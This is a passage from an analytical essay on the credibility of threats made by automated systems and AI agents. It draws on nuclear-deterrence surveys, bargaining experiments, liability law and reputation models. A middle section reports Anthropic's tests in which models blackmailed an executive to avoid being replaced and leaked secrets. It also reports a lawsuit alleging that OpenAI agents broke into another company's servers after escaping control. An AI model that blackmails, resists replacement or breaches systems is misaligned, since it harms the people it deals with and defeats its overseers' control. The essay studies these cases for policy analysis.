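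Leaders in a nuclear standoff are like two drivers speeding towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve and neither wanting a crash. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Leaders can make it harder for themselves to back down by putting missiles on high alert, letting junior officers launch them, or staking their reputation on a public threat, but somebody must still choose to launch. A computer that launches by itself removes that choice, and the risk of retaliation will not stop it unless someone has programmed it to take that risk into account. In the model's terms, the leader gives up the override.

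The Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear launch process during the Cold War with a system called Dead Hand. Once switched on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. A person still made the final decision, and the system's purpose was to retaliate after an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether full automation could also help an aggressor.

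### The invasion of Estonia

In their scenario, it is 2030 and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. Putin is still in power and the war in Ukraine ended in 2025. Respondents read different versions of what he says next:

- **Ambiguous threat:** Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, without saying what would follow.
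- **Explicit threat, human control:** Putin says Russia will respond to any such attack by immediately launching at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries.
- **Explicit threat, automated:** Putin makes the same threat and announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect the attack.

Both explicit versions added that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. In the automated version, intelligence had also confirmed that the system was on, so respondents had little reason to suspect a bluff.

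Credibility here means respondents' estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked. Respondents also said how far they would support Britain joining the attack, which would cross Putin's red line. A threat is effective if it reduces this support, whether or not people find it more credible.

### What automation changed

The researchers ran the experiment three times. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

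| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Respondents** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **Told who makes the final decision** | Yes | No | No |
| **Perceived chance of a launch if NATO attacks** | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| **Willingness to back down** | Higher | No clear difference | Support for attacking about 9 points lower |
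| **Perceived chance of an accidental launch** | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated system strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read that Putin would decide. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it under either explicit threat.

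The first study's text said outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second study, along with its counterpart in the human version, because a real system might well include an override. The automated threat was still more credible than the human one. People were also slightly more willing to back down in response to it, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

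In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the researchers report that credibility rose by over 13 points in a survey of more than 1,000 citizens. The sample size suggests that this figure comes from the second study. If so, removing the sentence did not weaken the effect.

Respondents may have taken "completely automated" to mean that nobody could intervene, or they may just have found the idea of AI launching nuclear weapons frightening. Separating these explanations would require another version of the experiment, in which the system launches automatically but Putin has a stated time to cancel. That version would also be the most relevant to firms, since an AI agent normally acts by itself while its principal keeps the power to stop it.

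Making the threat explicit also made it more believable. In the first study, 35 per cent of respondents thought a launch more likely than not after the ambiguous threat, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit one. Among MPs, the average estimate was 34.3 per cent for the ambiguous threat and 38.5 per cent for the explicit threat under human control. Automating the explicit threat raised the MPs' average by only 0.6 points.

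### The promise inside the threat

Like the ransomware demand, Putin's threat contains a promise that Russia will not launch if NATO stays out. The study has no separate condition in which Russia makes a promise, but its question about accidents comes close to measuring whether people believed this one. Respondents judged how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO never crossed the line.

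In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by 12.3 points if NATO attacked and by over 13 points if it did not. Human control therefore made the threat less credible and the implied promise not to launch without an attack more credible. The model predicts this when the person who can override the system would rather not launch. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing both effects at once.

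A Soviet false alarm shows how an override can protect such a promise. In September 1983, an early-warning system wrongly reported an incoming American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors, who might have retaliated.

One weakness of the comparison is that the question covered only accidents. A respondent who trusted Putin not to launch by mistake could still have expected him to break his word on purpose. The MPs also saw little difference in the risk of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith than the public in the testing a country would do before using such a system.

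The promise matters because the other side gains from giving in only if doing so makes it safer. Holding back lowers NATO's risk by the chance of a launch if it attacks minus the chance if it doesn't. In the first study, automation raised both chances by about the same amount, so holding back would have prevented about as much risk as under human control. For the MPs, the gap was about 12 points under human control and 11 under automation.

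A retailer whose agent nobody can stop would face the same problem. In the earlier example, publication would cost the supplier £10,000 and the price cut £4,000. The agent alone carries out a threat seven times in ten, and the supplier gave in because the example assumed that doing so would prevent publication. But if the agent also keeps its promises only seven times in ten, it will publish the data three times in ten even after the supplier cuts its price. Giving in then lowers the chance of publication from 0.7 to 0.3, which saves the supplier £4,000 on average. The price cut costs the same amount, so the supplier gains nothing by agreeing.

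People in the survey evidently did not reason this way, since they became more willing to back down even though backing down had become no more useful. In the first study, perceived credibility accounted for somewhat more than a quarter of automation's effect on their willingness to back down. Some of the rest may have been a reaction to how dangerous the situation seemed.

### Why MPs backed down without believing the threat more

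The result for MPs is the oddest of the three. They thought a launch about equally likely whether or not it was automated, yet automating the threat reduced their support for crossing the line by about nine percentage points, or ten or eleven of the 117 respondents. Each MP read both explicit versions in random order, which makes a small sample more informative. A difference this large would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time, but the researchers examined three outcomes, so this one result is weak evidence.

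Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible explanations if the effect is real. One is that MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated system, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer as they might with a person. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong might be infinite. Backing down does limited harm, but the harm from nuclear war may be unlimited.

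This explanation assumes that MPs dislike being unsure of the odds. Someone who only weighed each outcome by its probability would treat an estimate of 39 per cent the same way whether or not they were confident in it. Asking MPs for a range as well as a best guess would show whether automation made them less certain.

They also suggest that MPs thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public if they could point to something as unprecedented as a computer with nuclear weapons. Software may therefore give both sides an excuse. A retailer that withdraws a threat can blame its agent, and a supplier's purchasing director who gives in could tell the board that it was impossible to argue with a machine.

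MPs may also have doubted that Putin would really hand over the decision. Suppose a system beyond anyone's control would certainly launch, and that otherwise the chance of a launch is the 38.5 per cent that MPs gave for Putin. To reach 39.1 per cent, MPs would have to put the chance that the system really was beyond his control at about 1 per cent. This rough calculation rests on a difference that could easily be due to chance, but it shows how little the announcement changed their estimates.

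By contrast, the 12.3-point rise among the public implies a chance of about one in four if they initially thought a launch was as likely as not. Either way, few people seem to have believed that the threat could not be called off, even though they had read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on.

### Proving that nobody can intervene

A real government would find this harder still, because its opponents would have no confirmed report. In their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders dislike giving up control of important decisions, so other states will doubt that they have done it. A state could prove it by sharing the system's source code, but the enemy might then find a weakness. If automation makes threats more effective, states also have a reason to claim falsely that they have automated.

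They still expect some claims of automation to be believable. A leader who is losing a war may seem desperate enough to automate, and an autocrat who distrusts the army may prefer a machine to its officers. A public announcement also puts the leader's reputation at stake, and a state caught lying about automation will find it harder to convince anyone next time.

The threat can work even if it is not certain to be carried out. Schelling described nuclear brinkmanship as a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state raises the risk of a war that it would never start deliberately. If the harm is large enough, even a small chance that nobody can stop the machine may persuade the other side to back down.

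### What it costs to automate a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to provoke people as well as frighten them, making respondents see Russia as more threatening, want to spend more on defence, and be less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. In the first study, automation had no clear effect on these views, although explicit threats had all three effects compared with the ambiguous threat. Any explicit nuclear threat may already have pushed opinion close to its limit.

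The main drawback the study found is the public's greater fear of an accident. This fear could discourage a government from automating, because its own citizens might worry about losing control. Schwartz and Horowitz note that it could also strengthen the government's threat if the other side retreats to avoid a disaster. But this second effect depends on retreat making an accident less likely, and the survey asked about an accidental launch when NATO had stayed behind the line.

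The researchers are careful not to recommend automation. A computer can fail, an enemy can hack it, and it can act before anyone notices a mistake. The researchers describe the changes in opinion as "meaningful but modest" and report that many people did not change their minds.

### Automation and commitment in other settings

Research outside the nuclear setting is thinner, and its findings are mixed. The American research organisation RAND described a wargame about a conventional conflict in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve, much as the steering-wheel argument would suggest. But the game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, possibly because a state can more easily ignore the loss of a drone than the death of a crew. The speed of the autonomous systems also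 led to unintended escalation.

*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, a theoretical article, examines a different way automation could strengthen threats. Using force with autonomous weapons risks fewer lives and takes less money and political support. The article argues that a strong state facing a much weaker one can therefore make believable threats without costly signals such as stationing troops in harm's way. The leader keeps full control but has less to lose by going ahead. In the model, automation lowers the cost of carrying out the threat, and accountability raises it again.

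Driverless cars are an everyday case in which automation may weaken a threat. A car approaching a crossing is in effect a threat to anyone who steps out, and pedestrians usually wait because a human driver might not stop. If they know that the software always brakes, they can walk out whenever they like. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, studied this argument using a virtual-reality game with 36 people. They objected that the argument ignores social pressure, since other people may disapprove of someone who takes advantage of a car that always brakes.

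The carmaker cannot brake in time itself, but it chose the software and would have to answer for the injuries if its cars did not stop. So automation makes a threat more credible only if people expect the machine to be more ruthless than its owner. A supplier who knows that a retailer's AI agent runs on a cautious model may find the agent's threats less believable than those of the retailer's head of purchasing.

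Laboratory bargaining experiments test more cleanly what happens when people give up the ability to back down. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide €12. One proposed a split and the other accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, responders could first bind themselves to refuse anything below an amount they chose, and the proposer saw that amount before making an offer.

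A purely selfish responder should demand €10, because the proposer's best option is then to accept the remaining €2. Responders instead used their irrevocable threats mainly to secure a fair share, demanding about half the money or slightly more. In the later rounds almost every pair reached a deal, while many bargains still failed in the version without commitments.

In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders chose how much they would pay if they backed down from a threat. Proposers were more likely to give in when this penalty was high enough to make the threat fully credible, but fewer than 40 per cent of responders set it that high. Outside the laboratory, a responder would struggle to find anyone to collect such a penalty, since the proposer would never claim it.

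In these experiments the commitment was visible and certain, whereas respondents to the nuclear survey had to imagine such a commitment. Visibility may also matter for delegates. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's description of an earlier experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, either side benefited from using a delegate whose incentives the opponent could see.

The closest counterpart for promises is *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. In the collective risk dilemma, group members keep their own money only if contributions to a common fund reach a target. Groups cooperated more and reached the target more often when people delegated their decisions to artificial agents, which could not be tempted later to contribute less. But participants wrongly expected artificial agents to contribute less than people. People may therefore put little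 trust in an agent bound to keep its promises until they have seen it do so.

### From Putin to a retailer

Unlike an accountable firm, Putin cannot be held liable in court for carrying out his threat. In the scenario, the prospect of retaliation restrains him. Retaliation partly serves the same purpose as liability in the model, because it gives the person with the override a reason not to go ahead. It also comes from the victims of the threat, who are the people with a grievance.

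The survey did not vary that restraint. Every respondent considered the same Putin facing the same nuclear-armed alliance, and only his control over the launch changed. The results therefore support the part of the argument about override, at least among the public, but do not test the effect of accountability. A survey could test both by also varying what Putin had to fear from launching, for example by telling some respondents that Russia had a defence against retaliation. Automation should make less difference among those respondents, because a leader with little to fear might launch anyway.

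Even that test's results might not apply to firms. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may also affect conventional threats but leave the question to future research, and no published experiment appears to have compared automated and human-controlled threats made by a business. A supplier deciding whether to cut its price by 10 per cent has less at stake than an MP contemplating a nuclear attack, so it is less likely to give in because of a small chance that the threat will be carried out.

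An experiment with firms would also have to account for sympathy towards the people behind an agent. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people divide 100 points with a GPT-based agent through a series of offers, where delay reduced what each side received. People were significantly more willing to accept unfair offers from the agent when its earnings might benefit another participant, even though that participant could not control the agent and bore no liability for it. If suppliers gave in more often to an agent with a named owner, they might be doing so to avoid costing the owner money.

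To copy Putin, a retailer would have to convince the supplier that it could no longer stop its own software. The supplier would know that the retailer pays for the agent's computing, controls its access to the files, and, as an accountable firm, has strong reasons to keep a way of switching the agent off. Suppose the supplier still thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the override is gone. With the earlier figures, the threat's credibility rises from 0.07 to 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.07, or about 0.23.

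The supplier would still do better to refuse. If it gave in, the chance of publication would be 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.03, or about 0.10. Agreeing to the price cut would therefore cost it £4,000 and save it only about £1,300 on average.

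## Blackmail by AI agents and the principal's liability for harm

In the nuclear survey, a president chose to make the threat, but language models have made threats that nobody ordered, in tests where they were given information that a company was about to replace them. A firm would normally cancel such a threat if it could, so the target has to judge whether the firm will act in time. If it doesn't, a court may have to decide who pays for the harm.

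### The replacement tests

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes tests on 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could send messages without a person's approval. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace Alex that day and that he was having an affair. They also implied that honest argument would not change Kyle's mind, so that blackmail would look like the only way to prevent the replacement.

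In the main version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, while the company was turning towards a more global outlook. In another version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model and counted the runs that ended in blackmail. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

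| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when the emails contained neither a planned replacement nor a conflict of goals. The prospect of replacement without a conflict of goals did not lead GPT-4.1 to blackmail anyone.

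When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 per cent but was still 37 per cent. In a related test, the models had a chance to leak confidential blueprints to a rival company, and all 16 did, at rates from 4 to 100 per cent. That test is closer to the retailer's case because the retailer's agent also holds commercial secrets.

These rates do not measure how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary work. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two of the Claude models misbehave, and Anthropic knew of no real case at the time. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it called the scenario real and 6.5 per cent of those where it called it a test. The developers have since released successors to these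 models, so the figures are not a guide to current agents.

They also measure only how often a model made the threat, not whether it would have exposed Kyle after he refused or whether a real executive would have believed the threat. A few runs suggest that some models would have carried it out. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Kyle's wife about the affair without making any demand first. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company. Kyle could not have prevented either disclosure by giving in.

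### A race between an email and a shutdown

Claude Opus 4 told Kyle that his wife and the board would learn of the affair if he went ahead, but not if he cancelled. If he could have shut the agent down the moment he read the message, he would have had little to fear unless it had already sent an email, because it can't send anything once it is switched off. The threat had force because the agent could send an email within seconds and the disclosure could not be undone.

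If the company had required a person to approve outgoing email, the agent's threat would have lost most of its force, even with the same model. The agent could still have written the same message, but Kyle would have known that a colleague had to approve any email to his wife.

The colleague, however, would then have learned about the affair. This problem is specific to blackmail over secrets. The supplier in the earlier example can complain to the retailer that its agent is threatening to publish cost data, because the retailer already has the data. Kyle's company might be glad to stop the agent, but to ask for help he would have to reveal to his employer some of what he wanted to hide.

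We can add timing to the earlier model. Suppose the retailer's staff review the agent's messages once a day and cancel any threat they find, and that the agent, if left alone, carries out 70% of its threats. If the agent gives the supplier 12 hours to answer, the chance that a review comes first is 50%, so the threat's credibility is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the agent gives the supplier one hour, that chance falls to 1 in 24, and the credibility rises to about 0.67.

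Publication would cost the supplier £10,000, and the price cut would cost it £4,000. This example assumes that giving in prevents publication. With the 12-hour deadline, refusing costs the supplier £3,500 on average, so it should refuse. With the one-hour deadline, refusing costs about £6,700, so it should give in. The two threats differ only in how long the retailer has to notice them.

If somebody could undo half the damage afterwards, the supplier's expected loss from refusing the one-hour threat would fall to about £3,350, so it would also do better to refuse. A threat to cancel the supplier's orders is weak because the retailer can reinstate them the next morning, whereas taking down published confidential data does not make it confidential again.

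A telephone call would help even more. If the supplier had a 0.9 chance of reaching someone at the retailer who would stop publication within the hour, the threat's credibility would fall to 0.07, as in the original example.

### Ordered, tolerated and unknown threats

The supplier's call works only if the retailer does not want the threat to succeed. From outside, the same email could come from an agent in any of three positions:

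- **Ordered:** the retailer's head of purchasing told the agent to make the threat.
- **Tolerated:** the head of purchasing has noticed that the agent threatens suppliers, and leaves it alone because prices are falling.
- **Unknown:** nobody at the retailer knows about the threat.

If the retailer does not know about its agent's threat, the supplier's obvious response is to tell the retailer, which can then override the agent. If the retailer ordered the threat, it is an ordinary threat by a firm, delivered by software. The supplier cannot hope that somebody will discover and stop it, so it has to rely on the retailer's fear of lawsuits and lost business when the time comes to publish.

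Tolerated threats are the biggest problem for the argument about accountability. Suppose one supplier in ten gives in and cuts its price by £4,000. Each threat then earns the retailer £400 on average. When a supplier refuses, the retailer cancels the publication, blames the agent and apologises. It never publishes anything, so it never incurs a penalty for publishing. The tactic works as long as enough suppliers fear that the agent is out of control.

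The retailer's excuse that it didn't know should become less believable with repetition. A supplier that complains about one threat and receives another next month will reasonably conclude that the retailer knows. But each supplier may see only its own emails, so a retailer with hundreds of suppliers could repeat the excuse for some time before they learned of each other's complaints. Deterring this would require a penalty for the threat itself or a way to take back what the retailer gained from it, and the ordinary law of threats provides both.

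### How the law treats threats

In common-law countries, a person who agrees to something because of an illegitimate threat, with no reasonable alternative, can usually have the agreement set aside for *duress*. If the supplier cut its price to keep its data private, it could ask a court to cancel the new price and order the retailer to repay the difference.

Using such a threat to obtain money is also a crime, called blackmail in English law and extortion in most American states. Under England's Theft Act 1968, the offence is making the demand. A manager who ordered the threat could therefore be guilty even if the supplier dismissed it and the retailer published nothing.

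Criminal law is less useful when the retailer did not know about the threat. Software cannot form a criminal intention, and if nobody at the retailer had one either, there may be no offender. A manager who tolerated the threats falls between ordering them and not knowing about them, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the manager knew and wanted.

If the agent publishes, the supplier can seek damages whether or not anyone committed a crime. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, including some the employer had forbidden. Since software is not an employee, a court might instead ask whether the firm took reasonable care in supervising it.

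The treatment of promises is almost the reverse, as the Air Canada case showed. The law helps people hold a firm to many of its promises, but it punishes the firm for making or carrying out threats of this kind. (Lawful threats, such as a threat to sue over a genuine debt, are another matter.)

Schelling observed that a threat is costly when it fails. The law on duress and extortion can also make it costly when it succeeds. Suppose the supplier gives in but has an even chance of recovering its £4,000. The successful threat is then worth only £2,000 to the retailer on average. A 5 per cent chance of a £50,000 fine would cost the retailer another £2,500 on average, leaving it with an expected loss of £500, so it would no longer profit from tolerating the agent's threats.

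However, the right to undo an agreement also makes giving in cheaper. With an even chance of recovering the money, the supplier loses an average of £2,000 from the price cut instead of £4,000, ignoring legal fees. Refusing the 12-hour threat still costs £3,500, so the supplier now does better by giving in to a threat it would otherwise have refused. The duress rule therefore makes threats less profitable for the firm but may make targets more willing to agree. This trade-off is good if the firm controls its agent. But if the agent pursues agreement for its own sake and ignores what a court may do a year later, its threats would work more often.

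### No blaming the machine in California

Duress and extortion were established in law long before AI agents, but the law has recently changed on how far a firm can escape liability by saying that its agent acted alone. An analysis for the California Legislature warned that defendants might deny liability because the AI system acted independently, since liability for harm traditionally depends on what people did.

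*Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone from asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. California's governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the rule is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The law firm Baker Botts gives its starting date as 1 January 2026 and notes that some developers had already tried to use this defence.

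That wording covers both the developer and the deployer. In California, a supplier could sue the retailer, the company that trained the model, or both, and neither could argue in its defense that the agent had acted autonomously.

The law does not make either of them automatically liable. The supplier would still have to prove its claim, for example by showing that the retailer had been careless. Under the California Civil Code, defendants can also dispute causation and argue that the harm was not foreseeable. Foreseeability could become the main point of dispute in cases involving unknown threats. Now that Anthropic has published its tests, a firm that lets an agent send email without approval will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected blackmail. The firm could reply that the tests were contrived and that its own model is much newer.

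Under California's rule, a retailer cannot escape liability by blaming its agent in court after publication. It can still blame the agent when withdrawing a threat, because a relieved supplier is unlikely to sue and so the excuse is unlikely to be tested in court. This works well for threats the firm did not know about, since the firm can use the excuse to retreat but not to avoid paying for harm. The rule does not stop a firm from tolerating threats and retreating whenever a supplier resists.

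### The suit over the Hugging Face break-in

California has since brought a case that may show how far a developer is liable for what its agents do without orders. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its AI had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing in July. OpenAI had itself disclosed the break-in.

The agents made no demand, so the case involves harm but no threat. It is still relevant because an agent's threat depends on the target believing that the agent can do harm before its principal steps in. The break-in happened even though OpenAI both developed and ran the agents and had a great deal to lose.

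Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Bonta contends that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of deceiving the public about its safeguards and withholding information from his investigation.

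OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It cites the technical and independent reports it has published, its notices to the affected organisations, and the safeguards it has strengthened.

The state, not Hugging Face, is suing, under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large. An agent's victims may not sue, as Kyle probably never would have, because they don't know what happened to them or prefer not to publicize it. Suits by the state are therefore a useful supplement to private claims.

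According to Smalley, the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If each person the company allegedly misled counted as one, and there were a million of them, the total would be $2.5 billion. How much the penalties deter depends heavily on how the court counts violations.

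The other remedies could matter more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he describes and a judge to order the company to change them. Damages and penalties give a firm a reason to supervise its agents better, but a court order could require it to do so, which would affect the override directly.

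### Liability that legislators have proposed

Members of Congress want to go further, though none of their proposals is law. On 19 November 2026, three representatives from both parties released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations, emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. California could therefore keep its rule against blaming the AI for harm.

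Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a later discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

"Unintended" fits unknown threats well. Suppose the retailer's agent publishes the supplier's data and nobody at the retailer or the developer wanted it to. The supplier, which has no contract with the developer, would have a claim against the developer. The developer would have a financial reason to build in safeguards, even though it never hears about the negotiation. A threat that the retailer ordered is harder to classify, since the developer did not intend it but its customer did. If developers had to pay for harm from those threats too, they would have a reason to watch what their customers ask agents to do.

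Other proposals have the same aim. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators from both parties calling for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, which the senators argue would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

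The European Union, by contrast, withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with agents. Part of that debate concerns who should be held responsible for harm during testing, before a company has sold anything. There is no deployer to share the blame then, and often no customer to complain.

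### Whom liability deters

The senators' argument is sound about companies' incentives, since a firm that expects to pay for its agent's threats will want to stop them. But the firm's liability may not deter the agent. In the blackmail tests, the models acted against the company they were working for, so making that company pay more would not obviously have discouraged them.

Liability could influence an agent that was trying to serve the firm. If the retailer's agent aimed only to maximise the retailer's profit, and knew that publication would bring in £3,000 but cost £7,000 in expected liability and lost custom, it would not want to publish, though it might still bluff. But an agent whose goal conflicts with the firm's interests would ignore the firm's losses or even welcome them. In the model, if nobody can step in, the threat's credibility stays at 0.70 however much the firm would have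 to pay.

Researchers could use Anthropic's scenario to test how a company's liability affects blackmail. One group of models would read that exposing Kyle would bankrupt the company, and another would read that it would cost the company nothing. If both groups made equally many threats, liability would not be influencing the models directly. People could also play Kyle and estimate the chance of exposure, with and without a rule that a person must approve outgoing mail. The theoretical model predicts that the approval rule would change their estimates a lot, and that telling them about the company's liability would change their estimates little unless somebody could block the email.

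Liability can still affect such an agent through decisions people make beforehand. In the leaking test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals. It leaked documents in 2 per cent of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first, and in 84 per cent when the goal concerned individual autonomy. A firm that must pay for leaks has a reason to choose its agent's goals carefully, and a developer has a reason to train models that behave well even when a deployer chooses poor goals.

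The retailer also has a reason to buy a better override. Suppose one supplier a year refuses a threat with a 12-hour deadline, and publishing would gain the retailer nothing because nobody there chose to make the threat. Daily reviews give the retailer a 0.5 chance of stopping publication, and more frequent reviews would raise that to 0.9. The extra reviews would prevent 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 publications a year on average. Each publication costs the retailer £5,000 in expected liability and £2,000 in lost custom, so the extra reviews are worth £1,960 a year to it, compared with £560 without liability.

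If the reviews cost £1,500 a year, only the retailer that can be sued would pay for them, and the credibility of its agent's threats would drop from 0.35 to 0.07. The agent would be no less willing to publish. The supplier also has to know about the reviews before it can safely refuse, because it can't tell from an email with a 12-hour deadline whether somebody checks the agent's messages every hour or once a day.

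## When accountability fails or a tough reputation pays

In the example so far, the retailer would lose money by publishing the supplier's data, so it cancels the threat whenever it can. A firm with thousands of suppliers might prefer to publish, because its other suppliers would then take its next threat seriously. This gain is *T*, the value of looking tough, in the earlier model. Since the 1970s, game theorists have studied when this gain is large enough to make a threat believable despite the loss from carrying it out.

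### Selten's chain store

In *The chain store paradox*, Selten (1978) imagined a chain with one shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war. Every rival knows what happened in the earlier towns.

| | The rival earns | The chain earns |
|---|---|---|
| **The rival stays out** | 1 | 5 |
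| **The rival opens and the chain shares the market** | 2 | 2 |
| **The rival opens and the chain starts a price war** | 0 | 0 |

The chain would like to threaten every rival with a price war. But in the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it would rather share the market and earn 2 than fight and earn nothing. The last rival knows this and opens regardless of what happened in earlier towns. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't keep the last rival out, so the chain shares there as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 rivals open, and the chain earns 40.

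The chain could do better by ignoring this logic. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) supposes that the chain fights the first seven rivals and the next nine then stay out, so it earns 45 from those nine towns alone. The reasoning from the last town backwards has no flaw, but Selten thought deterrence the more plausible outcome and called the conflict a paradox.

### How a small doubt makes fighting pay

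The reasoning holds only if every rival is certain that the chain dislikes price wars. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) assumed that rivals see a small chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it profits from price wars or simply enjoys them. An ordinary chain can then gain by acting tough, because the first time it shares a market, every later rival learns that it is ordinary and enters.

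With Selten's payoffs, a rival should stay out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not. In the last town, an ordinary chain always shares the market, so the rival stays out only if it thinks the chance that the chain is tough is above 1/2.

In the town before that, an ordinary chain has some reason to fight, since a price war raises the last rival's estimate of the chance that the chain is tough. But if an ordinary chain always fought there, the last rival would learn nothing from a price war. In equilibrium it fights just often enough for a price war to raise that estimate to exactly 1/2. If the estimate starts at 10 per cent, the overall chance of a price war must be 20 per cent, because a tough chain would account for half of that. The chance of a fight is double the initial estimate, so the second-last rival stays out if its estimate exceeds 1/4. With three towns left the threshold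 is 1/8, and it halves again with each extra town.

A 10 per cent doubt is therefore enough to keep out the first 17 of the 20 rivals. The chain earns 85 from those towns without fighting, compared with 40 if it shared all 20. Kreps and Wilson point out that even a doubt of one in a thousand deters rivals while more than ten towns remain.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar result in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, but rivals in their model have a different doubt. They suspect that the firm might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. That suspicion is rather far-fetched when a board of directors decides how to respond, but reasonable when software does. A rival that gets an email from an AI agent cannot see the agent's instructions, and the firm could easily have told the agent never to give way.

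Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it. Their real examples include the "fighting ships" that shipping companies sent to undercut new competitors in the early twentieth century. They admit it is hard to tell whether the companies did this to deter other competitors from entering.

Deterrence of this kind has limits. An impatient chain cares too little about later towns to fight the first rival. With Selten's payoffs, this happens if it values a payoff in the next town at less than 40 per cent of the same payoff today. Kreps and Wilson also studied a single rival that keeps returning and has its own reputation to protect. Each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, and both can lose money for a long time. A retailer whose agent threatens a large supplier every month could end up in such a contest.

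### One firm and thousands of opponents

An insurer deals with many more opponents than Selten's chain. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims of £500 each, and its agent tells every claimant that the insurer will fight the claim in court. Fighting one claim costs £2,000 in legal fees, so paying any single claimant would be cheaper. But if the insurer fights 100 claims, and 1,000 other claimants hear about this and drop theirs, it spends £200,000 on fees and saves £500,000.

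The insurer has assets and a reputation to protect, and it can overrule its agent at any time. None of this helps the claimants, because the insurer's size makes the threat profitable, so the insurer doesn't want to overrule the agent.

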